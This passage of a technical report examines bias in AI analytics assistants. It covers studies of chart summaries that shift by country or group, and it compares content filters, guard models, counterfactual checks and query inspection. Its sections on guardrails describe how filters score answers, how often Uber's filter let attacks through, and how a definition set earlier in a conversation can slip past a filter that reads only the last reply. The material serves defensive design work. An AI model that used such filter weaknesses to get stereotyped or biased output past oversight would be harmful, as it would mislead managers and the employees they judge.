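With a cut-off of 0.05, about 5% of these pairs, or 88 of 1,770, would appear significant by chance even if a model ignored country names. Mahbub and colleagues describe no correction for multiple tests. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which would lower it to about 0.00003.

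GPT-4o-mini has nine times as many significant pairs as chance would produce on average, so its result is unlikely to be a coincidence. The lowest shares are harder to judge. Each model wrote only one response per chart and country, at a setting that lets the wording vary from run to run. Because each country belongs to 59 pairs, an unusual set of responses for one country could make dozens of pairs significant.

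Comparing whole income groups takes only three tests per model. GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3.5 showed significant differences in all three, and Claude-3-Haiku and LLaVA-NeXT in two, with richer countries tending to receive higher ratings. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Qwen2-VL showed none, so the Australia and South Sudan example comes from a model with no clear general preference for rich countries. This result needs some caution because the published statistics contradict each other. For Gemini-1.5-Flash's comparison of high- and low-income countries, the paper gives a z-value (a standardised measure of the difference) of −26.70 and a p-value of 0.72, but a z-value that far from zero implies a p-value close to zero.

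The debiasing prompt added a sentence telling the model that the country was working very hard to improve the sector in question. The share of significant pairs fell for four models, by almost half for GPT-4o-mini, but rose for Claude-3-Haiku and Qwen2-VL. Nothing in the chart supports the added sentence, which makes it an odd remedy even where it works. On one chart with a stable trend, it raised Afghanistan's rating from 3 to 9. A company that wanted accurate summaries would gain little if the prompt made unduly negative ones unduly positive.

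GPT-4o-mini treated the same fall in birth rate as positive for the Netherlands and negative for Chad. The country can be relevant, because a falling birth rate can have different consequences in different places. Mahbub and colleagues accept this, but see no clear justification for the difference in the model's answers.

*Same Chart, Different Story* (Rahman, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to groups of people and to newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. The study used 820 charts and changed only the group in the prompt: White or Black, high-income or low-income, young or old, male or female, Christian or Muslim, citizen or immigrant. GPT-4o described a decline on a chart of youth unemployment as "substantial improvement" when the group was White youth, but reported a "lack of meaningful progress" when it was Black youth.

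The researchers compared the meaning of the two responses in each pair, rather than their sentiment. They masked the group names, turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the distance between the lists. After inspecting 200 pairs, they treated a distance above 0.10 as a real change in the story. For citizens and immigrants, 84% to 97% of pairs from the four commercial models exceeded that threshold. For White and Black people, the share was 74% to 90% for three of these models but only 9% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

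The distance does not show which group was treated worse. Rahman and colleagues also don't report how much two responses to an identical prompt would differ, so some of the shift may be ordinary variation. As a rough check, Claude 4 Sonnet's average distance was only 0.02 for race, so random variation is unlikely to explain its 0.21 for immigration status. Both chart studies also demanded a "polarized" opinion, which is a bigger problem for applying their results to business use. A manager who asks for a plain summary would probably get milder language, and the difference between groups might shrink too.

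Rahman and colleagues reduced the shift by hiding the group name while a model extracted the facts from the chart. They then generated both versions from those facts and rewrote them if they diverged. For GPT-4o, the share of White and Black pairs above 0.10 fell from 74% to 17%. Some of this improvement follows directly from the rewriting prompt, which asks for nearly identical wording. Differences in tone and emphasis remained in some examples.

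Models' decisions seem less sensitive to group names than their descriptions are. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that swapping demographic details changed an average of 2.2% of decisions across 11 models. The rate did not exceed 4.7% in any of the ten domains, which include hiring and finance, and the paper treats anything up to 5% as noise. In finance, by contrast, an analyst's credentials or the framing of the request changed about one in five investment recommendations. This suggests that how a manager phrases a question may matter more than which group it mentions. These results don't contradict the chart studies, because a model can recommend the same action for two groups and still describe one more harshly.

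### The cause

There is little evidence on the last step, explaining why a figure is high or low. No published test appears to examine the causes that current models give for differences in business data.

In one experiment, Rahman and colleagues asked models which of two groups a chart more likely represented, although the chart contained no information about either. Most models almost always chose a group. This is weak evidence of bias by itself because the published prompt lists only two options, even though the paper states that models could decline to choose. Comparing charts with good and bad trends is more useful because the same limitation applies to both. GPT-5 chose low-income people for 88% of the charts with bad trends and 56% of those with good trends. For Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 40% and 77%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rates were nearly the same for both.

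A model that associates bad figures with poorer people could easily give poverty as the cause of a bad figure. The immigration result is more reassuring for the attrition example, because GPT-5 did not associate bad trends with immigrants. It chose citizens for 84% of the negative charts and 79% of the positive ones.

*Talent or Luck?* (2025) examines how models explain people's successes and failures, rather than how they explain data. The models could attribute an outcome to internal factors, such as effort or ability, or to external ones, such as luck or task difficulty. They gave marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure. The answer about foreign-born employees follows the same pattern, since it blames the employees rather than the kind of work they do.

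Neither experiment gave the model data that contained the real cause, so neither shows whether a model would still blame a group when the figures explain the difference.

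## How a filter scores a single answer

An output filter passes or flags an answer based on its text. Most filters use one or more of four designs: word lists, trained classifiers, guard models with a fixed list of harms, and general models that apply a written policy. All four can easily flag the abusive answer about site A, so the answer claiming that "foreign-born employees tend to be less committed to their employer" is a much better test.

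### Word lists and patterns

The simplest filter searches the answer for words, phrases or patterns on a list and returns either a match or no match. A pattern is a formula that matches many similar phrases. The search usually takes well under a millisecond because it involves no model. Customers adapt the filter by editing the list. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails has word filters for profanity and for customers' own terms, according to the gateway vendor Bifrost. Microsoft's service can check text against a customer's blocklists as well as running its classifier, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Azure Content Safety*.

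A list that contains "worthless" stops the abusive answer. In the foreign-born answer, the only term anyone might list is "foreign-born", and that entry would block every report that breaks down staff by birthplace. A pattern can be narrower:

```
(foreign-born|immigrant) (employees|staff|workers) (are|tend to be) (less|more)
```

A word list can catch "foreign-born employees tend to be less committed". But it can also catch "foreign-born staff are less likely to leave", which may be a fact from the database, and miss "people from abroad rarely stay loyal". Stereotypes can be phrased in too many ways for a list to cover. A filter that searches inside words might also block sales figures for the English town of Scunthorpe, because its name contains an offensive word.

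### Trained text classifiers

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to train a text classifier. Developers collect thousands of texts, label them as safe or unsafe under a content policy, and train the classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier never receives the policy, so it infers the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common.

When an answer arrives, the classifier converts the text into numbers and combines them into a raw score *z* for each category, such as hate or violence. A common way to turn *z* into a score between 0 and 1 is the logistic function:

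score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. Commercial services often report coarser grades instead of these scores.

OpenAI says traditional classifiers respond quickly and cost little to run. Speed and cost both depend on the model's size, which developers measure in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. IBM recommends a filter with only 38 million parameters to customers with strict limits on delay. A model that small typically takes between a few milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds per answer, depending on the hardware.

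Customers can usually switch categories off or change the threshold, the score at or above which the filter acts. They can't change what the classifier has learned, because applying a new policy requires retraining it on new examples.

The foreign-born answer would get a high score only if the developers had labelled polite stereotypes as unsafe. IBM's small filter recognises hate, abuse and profanity, so it could work as intended and still pass the answer. A classifier for social bias would need closely matched examples, such as "foreign-born employees are less committed" labelled "biased" and "foreign-born employees leave more often" labelled "acceptable". Without the acceptable examples, it might learn to flag any sentence containing "foreign-born".

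### Guard models with a fixed list of harms

A guard model reads a list of harms along with the text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the prompt for Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. The prompt contains 14 numbered categories of harm, the conversation, an instruction to look for unsafe content and a reminder to judge only the last message. The model writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories, such as S10 for hate.

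A customer can also get a score from this reply. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text before it writes one. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, which covers the previous version, says that the probability of the first piece can serve as the "unsafe" score. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.3 and "safe" has 0.7, the model will normally write "safe", but a customer with a threshold of 0.25 would flag the answer.

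Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle grade, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers split their training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient model on one half. They then ran both models on the other half, marked the texts on which the two disagreed as controversial, and repeated this with the halves swapped. Customers choose whether to treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). A strict and a lenient model seem likely to disagree about a polite stereotype, so this setting could determine whether the manager reads the foreign-born answer.

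IBM's Granite Guardian checks a text against a single criterion, such as social bias or violence, and outputs yes or no. It can write out its reasoning first, which takes longer. Customers can also write their own criteria, though IBM advises testing these before use. Version 3.3 did slightly worse than guessing on a test of whether texts met several written constraints. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on texts that met them and on texts that did not) was 0.458. Version 4.1, released in April 2026, reached 0.844, according to Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*.

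Guard models are slower than small classifiers because they are much larger. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports median delays of 81 to 170 milliseconds for five general models with 3 to 30 billion parameters used as filters. Developers can make a guard model faster by shrinking it. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that removing redundant layers from an 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian reduced it to 5 billion parameters and made it 1.4 times as fast, without loss of accuracy.

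The definition of the relevant category matters most for the foreign-born answer. Llama Guard's customers can rewrite the category descriptions in the prompt, but Meta trained the model on its own definitions, and a new description may not fully override that training.

### General models with a written policy

In the most flexible design, the customer writes a policy instead of relying on a built-in list of harms, and can change it just by editing the text. The filter sends the policy to a model along with the text to judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a general model trained further for this task. It returns a verdict and the reasoning behind it.

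A policy for an analytics product might read:

> Flag an answer if it attributes a character trait, attitude or motive to people because of their birthplace, sex, age, religion or another protected characteristic. Do not flag an answer that only reports numbers for such groups, or that quotes a prejudice in order to report or reject it.

The foreign-born answer violates the policy's first sentence because it attributes low commitment to people born abroad. The job-mix answer and a table of attrition by birthplace both pass. But the policy would miss the shorter version of the foreign-born answer, which attributes the gap to birthplace without mentioning a trait. To catch it, the model would need attrition figures by job and a rule against unsupported causal claims.

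This flexibility makes the filter slower, because a model that reasons before it judges has to write its reasoning one token (a short piece of text) at a time. At 200 tokens a second, 400 tokens of reasoning take two seconds, which a manager would notice. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token, and the larger one uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* recommends the smaller version to reduce delay.

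OpenAI reduces the cost of running its own internal version by using small, fast classifiers to select which content needs the slower review. An analytics vendor could do the same, but its first stage would have to select more than just texts with signs of abuse. Otherwise, the foreign-born answer would never reach the model that could recognise the problem.

Written policies don't guarantee accurate judgements either. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which the model received several policies at once and had to match the reference label under every one. The larger version did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these figures. A model that judged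 five policies independently and was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right for only 47% of texts. Still, a customer with separate policies on bias, privacy and insults should test them together before combining them in one prompt. The model's written reasoning can help find mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the model applied the policy, because it can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy.

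### From scores to a decision

A filter with several categories needs a rule for combining them. The usual rule flags an answer if any category reaches its threshold. If *s* is the score and *t* the threshold for category *c*, the filter flags the answer when

s_c ≥ t_c for at least one category c.

The gateway vendor WSO2 applies Azure's classifier in this way, with a separate threshold for each category. The alternative is to combine the scores into one number, such as a weighted average, and compare that with a single threshold *T*:

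w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_n s_n ≥ T

The weights *w* add up to 1. The two rules can disagree in both directions. Suppose a filter gives these invented scores to the foreign-born answer and to a retailer's summary of delivery reviews, which quotes some abuse and a threat against a driver:

| Category | Foreign-born answer | Summary of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Hate | 0.15 | 0.45 |
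| Insults | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Violence | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Sexual content | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Highest score | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.32 |

With a threshold of 0.50 for every category, the any-category rule flags the foreign-born answer and passes the summary. A rule that flags averages of at least 0.30 instead passes the foreign-born answer, a clear case of social bias, because its low scores for violence and sexual content reduce the average. The same rule flags the summary, which is slightly suspicious in four categories. If the vendor added five more categories and the foreign-born answer scored zero on all of them, its average would fall to 0.10.

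Bias usually appears in one category, so the any-category rule suits it better. Its weakness is that false positives add up. If each of *n* categories wrongly flags a share *f* of legitimate answers, and the errors are independent, the filter wrongly flags

1 − (1 − f)^n

of them. With *f* at 1%, that comes to 4.9% for five categories and 13.1% for Llama Guard's 14. Real errors overlap, so the total is usually lower, but a company still has good reason to switch off categories it doesn't need. An attrition report has little use for a check on election information.

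The scores also measure different things. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, scores its classifier's confidence that a text belongs to a category, while Microsoft scores how serious the consequences of showing the text would be. A politely worded stereotype can be easy to recognize but mild, so a confidence filter might block it while a severity filter lets it through.

The setting names are also confusing, because "Low" means different things on AWS and Azure. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the "Low" filter strength blocks only content classified as harmful with high confidence, so it is the most permissive setting apart from "None". On Azure, "Low" is a severity threshold that flags everything from mild harm upwards, so it is the strictest setting. Microsoft's table labels it "least restrictive", which contradicts the description beside it. An administrator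 who moved from one service to the other and kept the same setting could get the opposite of what they intended.

No threshold is best for every policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* evaluates filters with F1, a score that combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. When the largest Qwen3Guard model switched from strict to loose mode, its F1 rose from 68.9 to 82.8 on one public set of user prompts but fell from 91.4 to 76.0 on another. The scores moved in opposite directions because the two test sets define "unsafe" differently, as two companies might.

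### Which harms current systems cover

Only one of these six systems has a separate built-in category for social bias:

| System | Closest category | Does it cover bias or stereotypes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Hate | Covers discrimination and criticism based on identity, but does not name stereotypes | Confidence from none to high |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate and Fairness | Yes, at a low severity | Severity from 0 to 7 |
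| Llama Guard 4 | Hate | Not in the definition used for training, but in an optional prompt text | Safe or unsafe, with categories |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Social bias | Yes, as a separate criterion | Yes or no |
| Qwen3Guard | Unethical Acts | Yes, together with insults, threats and other harms | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with categories |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | None | Only if the customer's policy does | Verdict and reasoning |

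Granite Guardian defines social bias as prejudice based on identity or characteristics. A claim that foreign-born people are less committed easily fits this definition. However, IBM intends the full model mainly for uses such as monitoring and spot checks, and its faster alternative checks only for hate, abuse and profanity. A customer who needs a very fast filter may therefore lose the social bias criterion, the only one that suits the claim about foreign-born people.

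Qwen3Guard's "Unethical Acts" category explicitly includes bias, discrimination and stereotypes, but it also covers defamation, extremism and other content. An administrator can't tell from a flag in this category whether the answer contained a stereotype or an insult, which makes it hard to set different rules for the two.

The Hate category in AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* includes content that discriminates against or criticises a group on the basis of an identity such as national origin. Read literally, that covers the foreign-born answer, but the classifier might not label it as hateful. If it did so with low confidence, only the "High" filter strength would block the answer.

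The exact wording of a category can matter a lot in Llama Guard 4. The model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, defines hate as responses that demean or dehumanise people because of characteristics such as race or national origin. That definition does not mention stereotypes, but the longer category text that Meta offers for the prompt includes a sentence that models should not perpetuate negative stereotypes. A customer who uses only the short category name, "Hate", leaves that sentence out.

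Microsoft's *Harm categories* puts positive statements about identity groups, and statements defending them, at level 2 of Azure's scale. Stereotypical and prejudiced statements are at level 3, and direct insults to identity groups are at level 4. Customers can choose a shorter scale that merges each pair of levels, so that 2 and 3 both become 2. On that scale, a filter strict enough to catch a stereotype also flags a sentence defending the same group. To catch only the stereotype, a customer needs the full scale and a threshold of 3.

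Microsoft's Foundry platform uses named levels and places stereotypes at "Low". For models that customers deploy through one of its standard services, Microsoft sets the default text filter to act at "Medium" and above, so a statement rated only as a stereotype passes. "Medium" includes descriptions of groups as inferior or deficient, and Microsoft's example is the statement that old people should not be hired to work, especially with computers. The answer claiming that foreign-born employees lack commitment could reasonably be rated "Low" or "Medium". The default works better for the retailer's reviews, since Microsoft places slurs in direct media quotations at "Low".

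### How much of the conversation the filter reads

Whether a filter should flag an answer can depend on the question. Suppose a training manager asks for stereotypes that a course on fair hiring should warn against, and the model replies, "Foreign-born employees are less committed to their employer." A filter that reads only the reply should flag it, but one that also reads the question has good reason to pass it.

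Context can also reveal bias, as with the reply that recommended a retention bonus. Meta tells developers to include the user's message when Llama Guard 4 checks a reply. IBM lets customers choose whether Granite Guardian checks a prompt, a reply or the last turn of a conversation.

To score an answer, a filter sometimes needs earlier messages as well as the latest question. A manager might write early in a long chat, "From now on, Group 2 means everyone born abroad", and later ask which staff should get short contracts. Without the earlier message, the reply "Group 2, because they are less reliable" looks like a remark about an ordinary customer or staff segment. A word list cannot connect the two messages, and a guard model could do so only if the routing layer sends it the whole conversation.

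Longer inputs take more time and computing power, so operators limit their length. Pal and colleagues reject any filter input above 4,096 tokens before the model reads it, which affected 2.1% of the traffic they measured. Even the whole conversation may not include the four rows of attrition by site and job that the filter would need to detect that the explanation for the gap is false.

### Four architectures compared at Uber

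Pal and colleagues, most of them at the ride-hailing company Uber, compared four architectures for filters that keep AI agents within their assigned tasks. They used the same comparison for input and output filters:

- **Embedding search** measures how close a text's meaning is to that of stored examples of allowed and blocked texts.
- **A fine-tuned classifier** learns from examples for a particular agent.
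- **A language model with a written specification** reads descriptions of what the agent may and may not do, then answers "allow" or "block".
- **A hybrid** uses embedding search for clear cases and a language model for the rest.

The paper publishes this comparison as ratings, without measured accuracy for each architecture:

| Architecture | Delay | Classification | Transfer to other agents | Operational complexity |
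|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | Lowest | Low | Low | High |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Higher | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Hybrid | Higher | High | High | High |
| Language model | Higher | High | High | Low |

Embedding search was fastest, but someone had to maintain examples for every agent, and it handled unfamiliar requests poorly. The fine-tuned classifier performed worse when an agent was new or its task changed. Uber chose the language model because one model could serve many agents with different written specifications.

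Qwen2.5-3B was the fastest model at 81 milliseconds, but it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. Uber deployed Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took 95 milliseconds and approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests. It also let through 15% of a general set of attacks, more than any other model in the comparison. Uber accepted this in exchange for blocking far fewer legitimate requests.

After Uber redesigned the software that runs the model, median delay fell to between 19 and 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls took no more than about 61 milliseconds. The model is fast partly because it writes a single token with no explanation, and because about 93% of each input is fixed instructions that the system can process once and reuse. These figures exclude network and application delays, but they show that a filter can apply a written policy without taking seconds.

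Pal and colleagues then tested different specifications on 2,000 messages, about half of which the filter should have blocked because they were attacks or fell outside the agent's task:

| What the model received | Accuracy | Wrongly approved | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| List of allowed tasks | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Allowed list, refined after errors | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
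| List of forbidden content | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The refined list also did well on messages that were not used to refine it, with 96.0% accuracy. The list of forbidden content caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of harmless messages that were outside the agent's task.

These results come from a mixture of user requests and agent replies, most of them synthetic, and none of the tests measured social bias. But they suggest that a list of forbidden content is weak against problems its author did not anticipate, and most harm categories are such lists. A list of allowed content would not automatically catch the foreign-born answer either. An analytics assistant is meant to explain attrition, so a broad entry such as "explains staff figures" would let the answer through. A narrower entry could allow only explanations based on figures in the query result,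 but the filter would then need to receive that result.

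## Checks that compare answers or inspect the query and the data

The filters in the previous section score one answer at a time, but some bias appears only when answers are compared. An answer that calls 18% attrition "worrying" at one site looks unfair only beside another that calls the same rate "healthy" at a different site. To detect this kind of bias, a filter that receives one answer generally has to obtain a second or rely on tests that someone ran earlier, though there are useful exceptions.

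### Does the filter need a second answer?

Unequal treatment is, almost by definition, a relation between cases. In *CertiFair*, a method for proving that a classifier is fair, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) require the classifier to give similar people the same result. They call this a hyperproperty, meaning a property of pairs or sets of a program's runs, so no single run can violate it. But a single answer can be biased in other ways. For example, "Foreign-born employees tend to be less committed" is biased regardless of what the model writes about anyone else.

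A single answer usually covers only one of the two sites being compared, though it could cover both. A fixed rule can also remove the need for a second answer. For example, a company could require summaries to call attrition above 15% "high" and to use no other adjective for it. A filter that receives the attrition figure can then check each answer separately, and if every answer follows the rule, two sites with 18% attrition get the same word. The rule makes the prose stiff, and it doesn't govern how the answers explain the attrition.

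The last step does not take into account answers the model has already given. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that stores the inputs and outputs of a running classifier. For each new decision, it searches for similar past inputs that led to a clearly different output and shows them to a reviewer. This took up to a few seconds per decision for models with more than 350 million parameters. Models trained to treat similar inputs alike still produced many such pairs, so the training did not remove the need for monitoring.

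Classifier outputs are much easier to compare than paragraphs. A monitor can work only if a similar case has already occurred, so it would suit monthly site reports better than a manager's one-off question.

### The counterfactual check

Where no comparable answer exists, the filter can have the model write one. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They call a classifier *f* counterfactually fair if

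|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text *x* and every version *x′* with a different group, where ε is the largest gap the tester accepts. The gap here is 0.96. An analytics assistant produces text instead of a score, and two good answers can differ in wording. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore requires similar behaviour on the task, not identical text. For the attrition question, the check could work like this:

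1. Take the prompt that contains the query result and change only the group, for example from "mostly foreign-born" to "mostly locally born".
2. Send each version to the model several times.
3. Score how favourably each answer describes the staff, from 1 to 10.
4. Compare the gap between the average scores with the gap that random variation would produce.

The check has to make the swap after the query runs. If it replaced site A with site B in the manager's question, the database would return different figures, so the answers ought to differ.

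A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a comparison needs several answers from each prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, point out that with only one answer from each, the effect of a change in the prompt cannot be distinguished from this randomness. They use a permutation test. Suppose four answers about the "foreign-born" site score 3, 4, 3 and 4, and four about the "locally born" site score 6, 5, 6 and 7. The averages are 3.5 and 6, a gap of 2.5. If the swap made no difference, every division of the eight scores into two sets of four would be equally likely. Only 2 of the 70 possible divisions give a gap this large (the actual one and the same one with the sets exchanged), so chance would produce it about 3% of the time.

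Rauba and colleagues shuffle answers in the same way but compare their meanings instead of scores. When they told GPT-4 to answer a health question as a medical practitioner, its answers shifted by 0.25, which chance could explain, unlike the shift of 0.32 for a comedian, which was harder to attribute to chance. A company that acted on every shift above 0.2 would have acted on both, even though the first may have been noise.

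Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't fully solve this, because its answers can still vary between identical runs. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency-room triage, measures that variation for this reason. Its estimate is approximate because the repeat runs and the main test used different hosting services for the same model. A company whose routing layer uses several hosts for one model would have the same difficulty.

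#### What it costs

With *m* swaps and *k* answers to each version of the prompt, the model writes *k*(*m* + 1) answers. The manager needed one of them, so the check adds

k(m + 1) − 1

calls. One swap with four answers per version adds seven. Three per version would add only five, but there are just 20 ways to divide six scores, so even a complete separation would have a 10% probability under chance. Testing more groups raises the risk of a false alarm. To keep the overall risk at 5% for five swaps, the Bonferroni correction requires each test to reach 1%, which takes at least five answers per version and 29 extra calls. If a model also does the scoring, that adds another 30.

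Running an ordinary classifier a second time takes little extra computation. *CAFP* (2026) reports an extra 1 to 2 milliseconds per 100 predictions for a simple model. But a language model's second answer takes about as much computation as its first. *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) tested 8, 16 and 32 altered versions of each input with Llama 3. Eight versions were enough to reduce bias, though more worked better.

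Testing before release requires far fewer model answers than checking live questions. A company with 200 typical questions, five swaps and five answers per version needs 6,000 answers each time it changes the model or the prompt. The same check on 1,000 live questions a day would add 29,000 answers every day. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) treats such tests like other software tests. Each test case records the purpose of the prompt, the earlier conversation, the model's settings and the similarity score that counts as a pass. The paper's method improved the detection of unfair behaviour by up to 60% over an earlier one. However, a pass applies only to the model and settings tested, and a company cannot test in advance every new question its managers will ask.

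A reasonable compromise is to run the full check overnight on a random sample of real questions. The results come too late for the managers who asked those questions, but the check uses the company's own data and doesn't delay any answers.

More runs won't help if the model is unfair to every group. Suppose that after the swap it writes that "locally born employees tend to be less committed to their employer". The scores match and the check passes, although the figures support neither this claim nor the one from before the swap.

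### When a swap changes the correct answer

The main objection to counterfactual checks is that the correct answer sometimes depends on the group. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. Their own questions include cases where US law allows or requires different treatment. For example, a shop that bans headwear may refuse a baseball cap but may have to accommodate a hijab.

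Business data contain similar cases. If 30 work permits expired during the year, "some employees had to leave when their permits ran out" may be a good explanation for departures among foreign-born staff, but it makes no sense for locally born staff. A check that required the same explanation for both groups would penalise the better answer.

This objection limits what the check may compare. An expired permit can justify a different explanation, but the same 18% doesn't justify a harsher tone. Garg and colleagues focused on non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer legitimate differences. Wang and colleagues pair questions in which a model should distinguish between groups with questions in which it should not. A company could test its check on both kinds of question to find out whether it flags justified differences.

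### Inspecting the query

A query can be biased even if the answer looks neutral. For example, a query that claims to count "unreliable" employees may actually count employees born abroad. Liu and colleagues, who built the BiaSpider benchmark, measured such bias in generated queries but did not try to prevent it. No analytics vendor appears to document a check for it, so the check described next is a possible design.

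Before the database runs a query, the application would parse the SQL (split it into its grammatical parts) and list every column the query uses, including those in filters, groupings and joins. It would then look up each column in the company's list of protected columns. If it found one there, it would flag the query unless the manager's question called for that column. Deciding that takes judgement, while the earlier steps are mechanical.

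| Question | What the query uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many unreliable employees work at site A? | `born_abroad = 'yes'` | Correctly flagged |
| How many unreliable employees work at site A? | `home_language <> 'English'` | Missed, because language stands in for birthplace |
| How many unreliable employees work at site A? | A saved view of staff with visas | Missed, unless the parser also reads the view's definition |
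| Are our promotions fair? | `GROUP BY sex` | May be wrongly flagged, because the question doesn't mention sex |
| Why is attrition higher at site A? | `GROUP BY site` | Passed, although the query leaves out jobs |

Because of cases like the promotions question, it would be safer to tell the manager "This count includes only employees born abroad" than to block the query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* recommends that people be able to inspect, challenge and override outputs that may be biased.

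Stand-in variables are the most serious gap. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu, 2018) re-examined online prices at the US retailer Staples, which charged more to customers who lived far from competitors' stores. People with low incomes tended to live farther away and so paid more, although income had no direct effect on price. A query that selected customers by distance would contain no protected column.

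Software can search for stand-ins by measuring how well one column predicts another. Salesforce's *Use Einstein Discovery to Detect and Prevent Bias in Models* describes this for predictive models, with an example in which the account name is a 90% proxy for the postal code. But in the attrition example, most of the staff at site A are foreign-born, so the site partly predicts birthplace, and a strict setting would flag the manager's own question. A company that doesn't record ethnicity also cannot measure which columns stand in for it.

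### Checking the numbers and the cause

Numbers are the easiest part of an answer to check. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that the model attach to each number a reference to its source value. Separate software then compares the number with that value under a stated rule, such as an exact match or rounding to one decimal place, and marks the number as verified only if it passes. A number without a reference is still shown, but without the mark.

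*DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that writes reports from databases. One of its developers checked 50 numbers by hand and found that 43 matched the cited query result, five did not and two were unclear. None of the queries was clearly wrong. Comparing each number with its source would have caught the five mismatches.

It would not catch the foreign-born answer, which may contain no false number. Solatorio warns that readers may take a verified number as a sign that the reasoning is also sound. Some claims in words, such as "most employees at site A are foreign-born", can still be turned into queries. *Evergreen* (2026) notes that systems of this kind fail on claims that require interpreting each row, such as claims about what customers complain about in their reviews. The claim "less committed" is even harder to check, because nothing in the employee table measures commitment.

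The claim about the cause is testable in part. If birthplace or anything else about site A raises attrition beyond the effect of jobs, a gap should remain between people who do the same job at the two sites. Salimi and colleagues use a standard formula for such comparisons, which averages the gap within each subgroup, weighted by the subgroup's share of everyone in the data. Half of the company's 1,000 employees work in the warehouse and half in the offices, so the adjusted gap is

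0.5 × (20% − 20%) + 0.5 × (10% − 10%) = 0

The original six-point gap disappears. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern Yule's association paradox, where a difference appears in the total but in none of the subgroups. It is a special case of Simpson's paradox, in which the difference can also reverse within the subgroups.

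Such cases are not rare. Salimi and colleagues built HypDB, which finds relevant columns and rewrites the query to adjust for them. They ran 1,000 random queries comparing two airlines' delays. Among the queries that showed a significant difference, adjustment made the difference insignificant in more than 10% and reversed it in 20%. In Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions, men had the higher admission rate overall, but adjusting for department gave rates of 32% for women and 27% for men.

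HypDB took from under a second to 65 seconds to find the relevant columns in five datasets, so a live check is conceivable. But the number of possible breakdowns grows exponentially with the number of columns. Twenty columns give about a million breakdowns, and some will shrink a gap by chance. A company would do better to choose a few in advance, such as job, grade and length of service.

The breakdown can also fail to separate two explanations. Suppose every warehouse worker was born abroad and every office worker was born locally. Site A would then be 80% foreign-born, and a breakdown by birthplace would produce the same groups as a breakdown by job. Both would remove the gap, and the company could not tell from the data whether birthplace or job mattered. To tell, it would need data on some foreign-born office workers or locally born warehouse workers. If foreign-born office workers also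 left at a rate of 10%, birthplace would look like a much weaker explanation.

Adjusting for jobs would also hide the effect of steering foreign-born applicants into the warehouse. HypDB therefore reports both a total effect and a direct effect, which excludes any effect that passes through another factor, such as the job. In the Staples case, the direct effect of income was zero, but poorer customers still paid more.

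### A second model as judge

Several of these checks need a judgement about language, such as how harsh an answer is or whether a question needed a particular column. A second language model can make this judgement, as in a filter with a written policy, though ideally it should also receive the figures. Before the model rates tone for a counterfactual check, the software should replace the group names with a neutral label, because the model's own associations with a group could affect the score.

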